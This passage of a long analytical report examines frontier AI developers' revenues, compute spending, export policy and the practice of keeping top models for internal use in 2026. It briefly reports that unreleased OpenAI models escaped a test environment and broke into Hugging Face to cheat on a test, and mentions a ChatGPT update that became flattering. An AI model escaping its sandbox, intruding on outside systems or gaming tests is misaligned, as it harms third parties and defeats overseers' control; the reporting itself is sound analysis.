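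Companies on both sides stand to gain from the policies they favour. Nvidia, which attacked the diffusion rule in January 2025, earns money from its chips no matter who uses them. Anthropic, which supported the rule, buys computing power and competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict. OpenAI has announced data-centre projects with partners in several countries, so it benefits from government help with exports. These interests are a good reason to check the companies' figures for the size of the lead and the revenue at stake, though they don't make any of the arguments wrong.

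The Chinese government rejects the US controls as an abuse of national security. Its commerce ministry condemned the diffusion rule, and after the warning about Huawei's chips in May 2025 it threatened legal action against anyone who helped enforce it. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. China also has a commercial interest in opposing the controls, since every country that Washington restricts is a possible customer for Huawei and Alibaba. It has been less supportive of open trade at home, where regulators in 2025 discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that the United States still allowed them to have, apparently because they worried more about long-term dependence than a temporary shortage of computing power.

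## Whether revenue from customers widens the lead

Leicht's first argument for exports was that they bring the US industry lasting revenue. A developer can spend that money on computing power to train a better model, and then sell more. Growing sales also persuade investors to fund computing power that revenue doesn't yet cover. But rival developers do the same with their own revenue, and they also receive some of the leader's.

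### How sales pay for computing power

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). It reached $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

By the middle of 2026, customers had paid for most of what Anthropic had spent. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June and still held about $132 billion, according to its stock market prospectus, which the AI writer Zvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It had therefore used about $9 billion of investors' money, while its revenue since the start of 2023 was about $21 billion. The comparison is rough because companies often record revenue before or after the cash arrives.

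Anthropic's next purchases depend more on money from investors than on money from customers. When the company listed in November 2026, at a value of around $1.5 trillion, the share sale raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). About $2 billion of that went to founders for shares they sold. The company's value was roughly 22 times a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. If that ratio held, another $1 billion of annual revenue would add $22 billion to the company's value, and selling 5% of its shares would then raise an extra $1.1 billion.

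The ratio can also fall quickly. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reported that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing some of its finances.

### What the two companies earn and owe

Anthropic has to publish its accounts, but most of what we know about OpenAI's comes from leaks and press reports. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest revenue. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays reports of an investor presentation about the third quarter. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites OpenAI's audited statement for 2025, which a journalist obtained and the Financial Times verified. The figure for OpenAI's computing commitments has the weakest source, Freedom Bunker's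 *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a partisan article that relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion (company filing) | about $10 billion (press reports of a presentation) |
| Annual pace of revenue | $68 billion (four times the third quarter) | about $50 billion at the end of November (unnamed source) |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion (company filing) | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion (press reports) |
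| Operating loss, 2025 | $8.1 billion (company filing) | $20.9 billion (audited but leaked) |
| Spending commitments, mostly for computing | $895 billion (company filing) | about $750 billion to the end of the decade (press report) |
| Latest outside funding | over $107 billion (company statements) | $11 billion of a possible $20 billion (press report) |

Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) attributed the higher figure for OpenAI's quarterly loss to the Financial Times. The lower figure matches the company's adjusted margin, so it probably leaves out some costs. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026) reported the funding, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

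The revenue figures aren't quite comparable either. When a cloud company resells a model, the developer can count as revenue everything the customer paid or only its own share. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) says Anthropic counts the full amount, unlike some competitors. Anthropic spent about 19% of its revenue on partner fees and marketing in the first half of 2026. Subtracting that 19% would leave annualized revenue of about $55 billion, still more than OpenAI's. OpenAI's figure fell by $20 billion within a month in the autumn, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

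OpenAI depends much more on investors. According to unnamed sources relayed in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), it expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, when it hopes to triple its revenue to $105 billion. That implies revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, so customers would cover less than half of that year's spending.

Anthropic's sales also have to keep growing. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported that Anthropic owes $70 billion of its commitments within 12 months. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) examined $630 billion of its contracts and found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of them by value. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026)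 pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

A fall in sales would slow Anthropic's research only later, when the company ran short of money for the next data centres. Until then, it would still have the chips it had paid for, and its researchers could use the ones that customers no longer needed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments.

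### Where the money goes instead

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had 12 cents of each dollar of revenue left after paying to run models for customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A year later it had 85 cents left, or 66 after partner fees and marketing.

Lower prices pass some of the gain to customers. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. That is about 3.5% of the quarter's revenue, so it explains little of the slowdown in growth from 144% to 47%. Anthropic says it kept its margins when it cut model prices in September, because the models had also become more efficient to run.

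Anthropic's computing costs rose. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reported that the company spent about $10 billion on computing in the third quarter and blamed its operating loss mainly on $5 billion of capacity it had bought under short-term contracts. Such capacity costs significantly more than capacity bought under long-term contracts.

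Much of this money goes to rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude and compete with Anthropic, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains. SpaceX's AI division, which makes Grok, also rents chips to Anthropic. Anthropic's contracts with these four companies total about $390 billion over periods of up to ten years. If the suppliers kept 30% of that as profit, they would have $117 billion to spend on their own AI or anything else.

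That overstates how much Anthropic's business helps its rivals, since they could probably rent scarce chips to someone else and can't train their own models on chips Anthropic is using. But the arrangement gives them some power over Anthropic. From early 2027, either side can end the SpaceX contract, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice.

Copying can also reduce what investors will pay. In *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, said he thought investors would worry mainly about distillation's effect on Anthropic's profits. The size of Anthropic's eventual share sale suggests that investors weren't worried enough to stop funding the company.

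### Research and serving compute

A chip can't serve a customer and run an experiment at the same time. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, found that demand for tokens across the industry appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

Anthropic has nevertheless devoted most of its computing power to training, research and its own use of Claude. Tom's Hardware estimates that these uses accounted for at least 66% of the company's computing costs in the first half of 2026. Paying customers accounted for at most 27%, down from at most 44% a year earlier, and free users accounted for the rest. These figures are partly estimates because Anthropic treats its computing power as one shared pool and doesn't publish the split.

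Research also takes the larger share in older figures. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving in 2025. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI reports $3 billion for training, $1 billion for other research and $1.8 billion (31% of the total) for serving.

In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing estimates for five leading developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). It has to work from incomplete disclosures. For OpenAI, the *AI Chip Users Documentation* starts from the electrical power of the computers the company uses, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025.

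At Anthropic's recent margins, serving customers pays for a lot of research. For each dollar it spent on serving in the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $4.50 left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. At that rate, a developer that moves a dollar's worth of chips from research to customers could buy several dollars' worth for research later. But this is an average, and the next customer may be less profitable, especially if the developer has to rent expensive short-term capacity. Anthropic also buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it gives up research long before it gains any in return.

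### Google and Meta

Google and Meta can pay for AI with profits from advertising. In 2024, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had an operating profit of about $112 billion, and Meta had about $69 billion. Google also sells AI services, but Meta can recover much of its spending without selling access to a model, by using AI to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

Price competition hurts an independent AI developer more than a company with other large businesses, such as Google. Suppose Google has $100 billion to spend from its other businesses and $20 billion from AI sales, while an independent developer has only $20 billion from AI sales. If a price war halves both companies' AI revenue, Google loses 8% of its budget and the independent developer loses half. For the same reason, a boom in AI sales helps an independent developer catch up with Google, or move further ahead if its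 models are already better.

Even these companies have limited funds. Meta is trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares. A June 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* found that, by the end of the year, the largest technology companies' investment was on course to exceed the cash coming in.

Money is also not enough to produce the best model. Google had been able to outspend Anthropic since Anthropic was founded, but in the autumn of 2026 Zvi thought that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and that Google's newest model almost certainly couldn't match it. This is only one writer's judgement.

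### An equation for the lead

The economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps studied how quickly people adopt new techniques in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). They assumed that the technology in use catches up faster when it is further behind the best available, and when people are better educated. A simple equation for an AI lead follows the same idea:

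dG/dt = a − cG

G is the lead in months. The leader's own faster research adds a months to the lead each year, and followers' copying removes a share c of it each year. A larger lead gives followers more to copy, so the lead grows when it is small, shrinks when it is large, and settles at G = a/c, where the two effects balance.

Selling widens this steady lead only if it raises *a* by a larger proportion than *c*. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and each case starts with a six-month lead.

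| | a | c | Lead after one year | Steady lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sales | 3 | 0.5 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Sales that help copiers a lot | 4.5 | 0.9 | 5.4 months | 5 months |
| Sales that help copiers a little | 4.5 | 0.6 | 6.7 months | 7.5 months |

In both cases with sales, the extra revenue raises *a* by 50%. In the second row, copying speeds up by 80% and the lead shrinks, while in the third it speeds up by only 20% and the lead grows.

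Followers' own revenue lowers a. Suppose research alone advances the leader 12 months a year and the follower 9, so a is 3. Revenue from sales then speeds the leader up to 13.5, which raises a to 4.5. If the follower also sells and speeds up to 10.5, a falls back to 3. With c at 0.6, the steady lead is then 5 months, which is smaller than if nobody had sold anything.

These are months of progress at the leader's original speed. Once both companies make 13.5 such months of progress a year, a lead of 7.5 amounts to only about 6.7 calendar months. Kokotajlo noticed this difference between a lead in ideas and a lead in time, and here it reduces the gain from selling but doesn't reverse it.

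Because new data centres take time to open, the lead can shrink before it grows. Suppose that, in the third row, customers start copying faster immediately but the extra revenue raises a only after a year. The lead falls from 6 months to about 5.5 in the first year and takes another five months to recover. A leader that expects the next year to be decisive might therefore refuse a sale that would widen its lead in the long run.

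### What is known about each term

The value of extra compute depends partly on how fast every developer's compute is growing. OpenAI's compute, measured by the electrical power it uses, roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. If a developer's research compute triples every year, having 20% more is like being two months further along, and having twice as much is like being about seven and a half months further along. These gains are one-off, so the leader keeps pulling ahead only if its compute grows faster than its followers' year after year.

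Higher revenue doesn't guarantee more computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic had much higher revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter but spent only about $19 billion on computing in the first nine months. Money from investors had made up for OpenAI's weaker sales.

Money may not be the main constraint on frontier computing. Epoch AI argued in August 2026 that Anthropic's expansion made financing unlikely to be the immediate limit. If chips and electricity are scarcer than money, part of any extra revenue only raises their prices, as Anthropic's costly short-term contracts suggest. The developer with the most money can still outbid its rivals for chips and electricity.

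More computing power doesn't translate directly into better models. Epoch AI found that the final training run takes only a small part of research compute, and much of the rest goes to experiments. A developer would normally run its most promising experiments first, so it probably learns less from additional chips. Nobody has published a good measurement of this effect at a frontier company. If AI systems take over the research, extra chips will also provide extra researchers, and the returns could be much higher. Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company is counting on this and will lose to rivals unless its models improve their successors.

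Customers' data can improve a model, but the seller may not need much of it. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on tens of thousands of requests that people had sent through its API, with human workers writing and ranking answers. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A seller with a hundredth of OpenAI's present traffic could collect that many requests quickly.

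User feedback improves models most on narrow tasks with a clear sign of success. In September 2025, Cursor reported that it had trained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. Users' approval is a less reliable guide for general chat. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. Contracts that forbid training on business customers' content also prevent sellers from using much of the most useful data.

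The effect of sales on c depends mostly on how much distillation rivals do and how much engineering help they get. Anthropic's figures on distillers are the best available evidence, but the company hasn't disclosed how much of its revenue came from distillers. Sales to hospitals or machine-tool makers probably raise a without adding much to c, so the mix of customers matters as well as their number.

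A company that releases a better model can gain customers quickly and lose them just as quickly. Freedom Bunker relays a Wall Street Journal chart that compares business spending on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, based on data from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. OpenAI's share rose from about 20% in January 2026 to nearly 60% in the weeks after it released GPT-6, then fell back to the mid-30s. OpenRouter's customers can switch between models more easily than most, so the chart probably overstates how much spending shifted overall.

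Many customers also spend more as they find new uses for a model they already have. Anthropic reported that its net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, even though Zvi considered its models weak compared with OpenAI's that quarter. During such a boom, a developer can lose its lead and still earn more each quarter, so rising revenue isn't good evidence that the lead is growing.

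## Keeping the best models for internal use

A developer that has trained the world's best model can reserve it for its own staff and keep selling an older one. It earns less this way, but without access to the new model, customers can't copy it and rivals can't use it to speed up their own engineering.

Several leading developers held models back in 2026 and nearly always gave safety as the reason. Three other motives would have led to the same decision, so outsiders often can't tell which motive mattered most.

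### Four motives

A model may be unsafe to sell because customers could misuse it, for example to break into computer networks, or because it might do things nobody asked for. Withholding the model does a lot to prevent misuse, because outsiders can't use it, but much less to prevent the model from acting against its instructions. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its unreleased models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to cheat on the test, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

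A developer may also keep its best models for internal use because it is short of chips. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) compares a research run that used 31 million tokens in 36 hours with a $200 monthly plan, which would allow about 3 million in the same time. At the highest list prices, the research run would cost about $1,250. If a model is at its best only when it uses this many tokens, few people will pay for it, and the chips may be worth more in the developer's own research.

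The third motive is to keep rivals from copying the model. Distillers react to new releases within a day, as MiniMax allegedly did with Claude, so each month of delay limits them to training on older models' answers for another month.

Finally, exclusive use of the model may be worth more than the sales. If a model can predict how a share price will react to a company's results, its owner would earn more by trading alone than by renting it to a thousand funds, whose trades would soon remove the profit. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues similarly that a developer with a narrow lead, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, might do best to use its newest model to build software products that competitors can't build with older ones. A six-month lead in models would give the developer roughly a six-month head start in each product, which is valuable in the long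 run only if customers stay after competitors catch up.

The same applies to AI research. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. But a developer can sell a model while using it for research. It has a reason to withhold the model only if buyers would use it to catch up, or if serving them would take chips away from research.

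### What developers held back in 2026

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that only selected companies could use Claude Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It gave safety as the reason, mainly the risks from the model's skill in cybersecurity. *Release tension* (2026) pointed out that exclusivity is also good marketing. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank on the first list, and a few days later the board of an Asian bank called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access.

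The AI critic Gary Marcus was more hostile, complaining in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had simply added some guardrails and put the model on sale. He compared the episode to 2019, when OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release. Several people who wrote that announcement later founded Anthropic. But a company that was sincerely worried about misuse would also add safeguards before selling, so the later sale doesn't show that the worry was insincere.

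In September, OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra to the public but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported. OpenAI had classed Astra as its first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework.

Google announced on 30 September that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), another partisan article, says Google released four frontier models in the Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November.

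OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. By mid-November, OpenAI was selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Other unreleased models became known through their mathematical work. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) described an advance by a "research version" of Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these points fit the hypothesis, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%.

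On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge claimed a proof of the whole Riemann hypothesis, developed with Claude. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked the proof on his own computer and knew of at least three other successful checks. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, said that a full assessment would take time. In September, OpenAI had claimed that its models had solved another of the institute's prize problems, about the equations of fluid flow. One of its unreleased models also helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

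Neither company seems to have explained why it didn't sell these models. They may have been too expensive to run, too valuable in research, or unfinished. Anthropic's phrase "research version" fits the last explanation, so Anthropic may not have been withholding a finished product.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) appeared in Axios four days after Alpöge's announcement. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's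 responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of a model. The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence for Anthropic's position.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive called for a legal limit on how fast AI may help build its successors, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Its researchers must now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before they use it to develop future models, except for safety work.

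| Case | Reason the company gave | Motive others inferred, or that would also fit | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | safety | publicity | safeguarded version on sale in June |
| GPT-6 Astra's cyber features, September | safety | none prominent | rest of the model on sale |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | safety | none prominent | other Gemini 4 models on sale from October |
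| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | safety | none prominent | successor on sale by mid-November |
| Mathematical research models, August to November | apparently none | scarce chips, research advantage | still unreleased in late November |
| Anthropic's future models, November | safety | research advantage | pause still in force in early December |

None of these companies publicly said it was withholding a model to stop rivals from copying it. But Anthropic has given that reason for refusing Chinese-owned customers, so the companies have almost certainly considered the risk.

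Anthropic's delay in training is the best evidence that safety was a real motive, because it slows the company's research as well as its sales. A company hoarding models to gain power would stop selling and train faster. The pause in releases is harder to interpret, since Anthropic's staff can use a new model for research after two weeks while customers wait indefinitely.

### How long withholding pays

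Suppose two developers each start with 100 units of computing power. One sells its models, puts 60% of its computing power into research, and uses the revenue to double the total each year. The other keeps its models to itself and puts everything into research, but without customers it can expand by only 20% a year.

| Research computing | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total after two years | Total after three years |
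|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 60 | 120 | 240 | 180 | 420 |
| Withholder | 100 | 120 | 144 | 220 | 364 |

The withholder has done more research than the seller after two years, but the seller overtakes it about five months into the third year. Withholding models to gain power therefore works mainly if the contest will be settled soon.

How soon the seller overtakes the withholder depends on their growth rates. If the seller tripled its computing power every year, as OpenAI roughly did from 2023 to 2025, it would overtake the withholder eight months into the second year. If patient investors let the withholder grow by 60% a year instead of 20%, the seller wouldn't overtake it until the start of the fifth year. The totals also weight computing equally in every year, which understates the value of the withholder's head start if early research produces AI that speeds up later research.

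A developer can also sell first and withhold later. If the seller stopped serving customers after two years, it could put all 400 units of its third-year computing power into research and finish that year with a total of 580, well ahead of either developer in the table. But its growth would then slow to 20% a year, and a competitor that had kept selling would overtake it about two years and five months after the first developer stopped. A developer that wanted power above all would therefore sell until shortly before the contest ended, if it could predict when that would be.

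The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects leading developers to increasingly keep their best models for internal use. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he argues that the drawbacks of releasing models will grow and the benefits will shrink as AI takes over more of the research. To release a model, staff have to build filters, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model in skills that don't help AI research, such as designing slides. The revenue from one more release also looks small compared with the gains from reaching superintelligence first.

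Even a delay of constant length would hold back more progress as models improve faster. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as a year ago, a three-month delay now holds back as much progress as a six-month delay did then.

In the past, developers moved toward releasing their models sooner. OpenAI finished the first stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for ten months, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*. Developers later released models fairly soon after testing them, which Redwood Research attributes largely to competition. Patel's prediction is therefore more plausible for a leader that no longer fears losing its customers than for a developer in the crowded market of 2026.

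### Between full release and secrecy

A developer that delays a release can still charge the usual price, but it has less time before competitors sell something as good. If it is four months ahead and waits three, it has one month left. Copiers get the same answers they would have gotten without the delay, but three months later.

A developer can immediately sell a weaker version of its best model. A law firm doesn't need a model that can break into networks, so the developer can remove this skill and keep most of its customers. But rivals can still copy the model's general skills and use them in their own engineering. Patel suggests that models on sale could also refuse to do frontier AI research. This would protect a lead more directly, although such research involves a lot of ordinary programming, so a filter that blocked it reliably would annoy many honest customers.

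A developer can watch a few selected partners more easily than the general public, and those partners can't hide among thousands of false accounts. The developer earns less from a few partners unless it charges them very high prices. The partners may gain more than if the model were sold to everyone, because their competitors can't buy it. For some weeks, JPMorgan Chase, a very large bank, was the only bank with Mythos Preview, so it received all the benefits that reached banking.

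A developer can also sell finished results. Some people in the debate that Mills described favour selling products for businesses, science and mathematics without giving customers the full model. Suppose a search that uses $100,000 worth of tokens finds a battery material worth $50 million. A developer that rents out the model gets $100,000, while one that does the search itself could get most of the $50 million. Customers usually have the factories and the knowledge already, but the developer would need a laboratory, patents and people who know the battery industry, so it could do this in only a few fields.

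Publishing a model's results gives away less than selling access to the model, but it still helps other developers. WFTV's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* reports that Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Other developers can train their models on published proofs. They also learn that a model can do this kind of work, much as they learnt from OpenAI's announcement of o1.

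### Pressure to release

A developer that withheld its best model would lose customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and office tasks behind Anthropic's growth. For a few months, a developer can keep selling its previous model, as Anthropic is doing with Fable 5.2, and customers may come back when it releases a better one. If it withholds the new model for much longer, competitors will probably be selling something better. As in Arora and Fosfuri's model, the developer will then have lost the revenue without keeping the capability off the market.

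Big Technology, which argued for keeping the best models internal, admits that doing so would probably demolish AI developers' API revenue. OpenAI's Sam Altman has disavowed the idea, saying of AI, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

Investors have tolerated a short delay so far. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its measures, after falling below their offer price in early trading on the day of the Axios report. The shares had been on the market for less than two weeks, and one day's trading is weak evidence about what investors would accept. Giving up the sale of frontier models would be very different from a six-week delay, because Anthropic has data centres to pay for.

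Staff may push their company to hold more back or to share more. Many of the employees in Mills's report wanted their companies to hold more back, and feared that executives would put profits first. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, so holding back for safety can help it hire. But Alpöge, eager to announce his proof, wrote "I just could not live if I waited even longer". A company that wanted to hide what its models could do would have to keep many people like him quiet.

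Governments may also intervene, as the US government did in June when it restricted Anthropic's models. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar called for the employees to speak to the public directly, and Senator Brian Schatz said it was indefensible to wait until next year to act. Patel thinks companies may still consider secrecy safer, because each public release that replaces more workers could provoke a backlash. The voluntary US testing process covers models that developers plan to release, so a company might avoid it by not planning to release a model. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments for models used only internally, too.

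People outside the companies would also know less about which models exist. *Model access for third parties* expects public models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. It speculates that AI might eventually speed up work inside the companies 60 times as much as work outside them, which would leave independent safety researchers with far weaker tools. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* says that progress that looks smooth to employees could look sudden to everyone else.

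One remedy is to let independent evaluators work inside the companies. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei proposed giving them the same kind of access as employees and letting them publish their findings, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this. But Zvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators aren't getting everything the companies promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

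Developers can also publish measurements of unreleased models. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores for how well its models predict text they haven't seen, where lower is better. He acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety standards were worth it. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, while the mathematical breakthroughs began with a model at about 0.76, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model, and warned that the measure covers only the first stage of training and is hard to compare between companies. Outsiders can learn from such figures that a stronger model exists, but they can't test the model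 themselves.

Patel's own remedy is to require developers to sell a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. He argues that a company that can't control a model well enough to sell it shouldn't let it design the next one. This argument is convincing for models that deceive their monitors or act on their own. It's less convincing for misuse, because a model might be safe with a few thousand vetted employees and still help a stranger make a weapon.

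The rule would also change who benefits first from a new model. For 90 days, rivals could buy access to it and perhaps distil it, while its maker couldn't use it to build the next one. Rivals would gain less if the model were set to refuse to help with AI research during that time, as Patel would allow. The leader would still have to let customers use the model for other purposes before using it for its own research.

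## What the measured gap between leaders and followers shows

If selling access helps followers catch up, they should be closer to the leader than they would have been without that access. Several organisations measure the gap, but they can compare only models that outsiders can test. As with the jet engines and trains, nobody can observe what would have happened without the sales.

### Months and points

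The gap can be measured in months, as the time between the leader's release of a model and a follower's release of one equally good, or in points, as the difference between their best scores on the same date. Epoch AI publishes both measures, using an index that combines dozens of tests and gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. Its scores for two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot show how the gap can grow by one measure while shrinking by the other.

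| | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 27 January 2026 | 20 April 2026 |
| Score | 148.2 | 151.6 |
| US model that had already passed this score | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 |
| Gap in months | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Best score of a US model on sale that day | 154.2 | 157.7 |
| Gap in points | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Moonshot got closer in months but fell very slightly further behind in points. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap jumped to 7.8 points, while K2.6 was still five months behind Gemini 3 Pro.

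A given gap in points represents less time when the leader is improving faster. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. A seven-point gap therefore equals six months at the faster pace and 14 months at the slower one.

Small changes in either measure mean little. Epoch AI's margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the gap. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, models also come out at intervals and rarely have identical scores. K2.6 scored between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so it was five months behind counting from Gemini and more than eight counting from GPT-5. The author prefers to fit a smooth line through each side's releases and compare the lines.

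### The latest figures

Most of the estimates in the table come from Epoch AI, including two listed in its *Open-weight models*. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reported the estimate by the US standards agency NIST.

| Measured by | Followers and skills | Date | Gap |
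|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | open-weight models, overall | October 2025 | 3 months, 7 points |
| Epoch AI | open-weight models, overall | January to May 2026 | 4 months, 8 points |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, overall | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| AISI | open-weight models, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
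| Epoch AI | open-weight models, furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | open-weight models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's four-month average gap is shorter than the gaps for the two Kimi models, probably because Epoch AI uses a different rule for deciding when one model has matched another.

AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this task as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. Followers may therefore be further behind on long tasks, though AISI has few such networks and treats this evidence as weaker.

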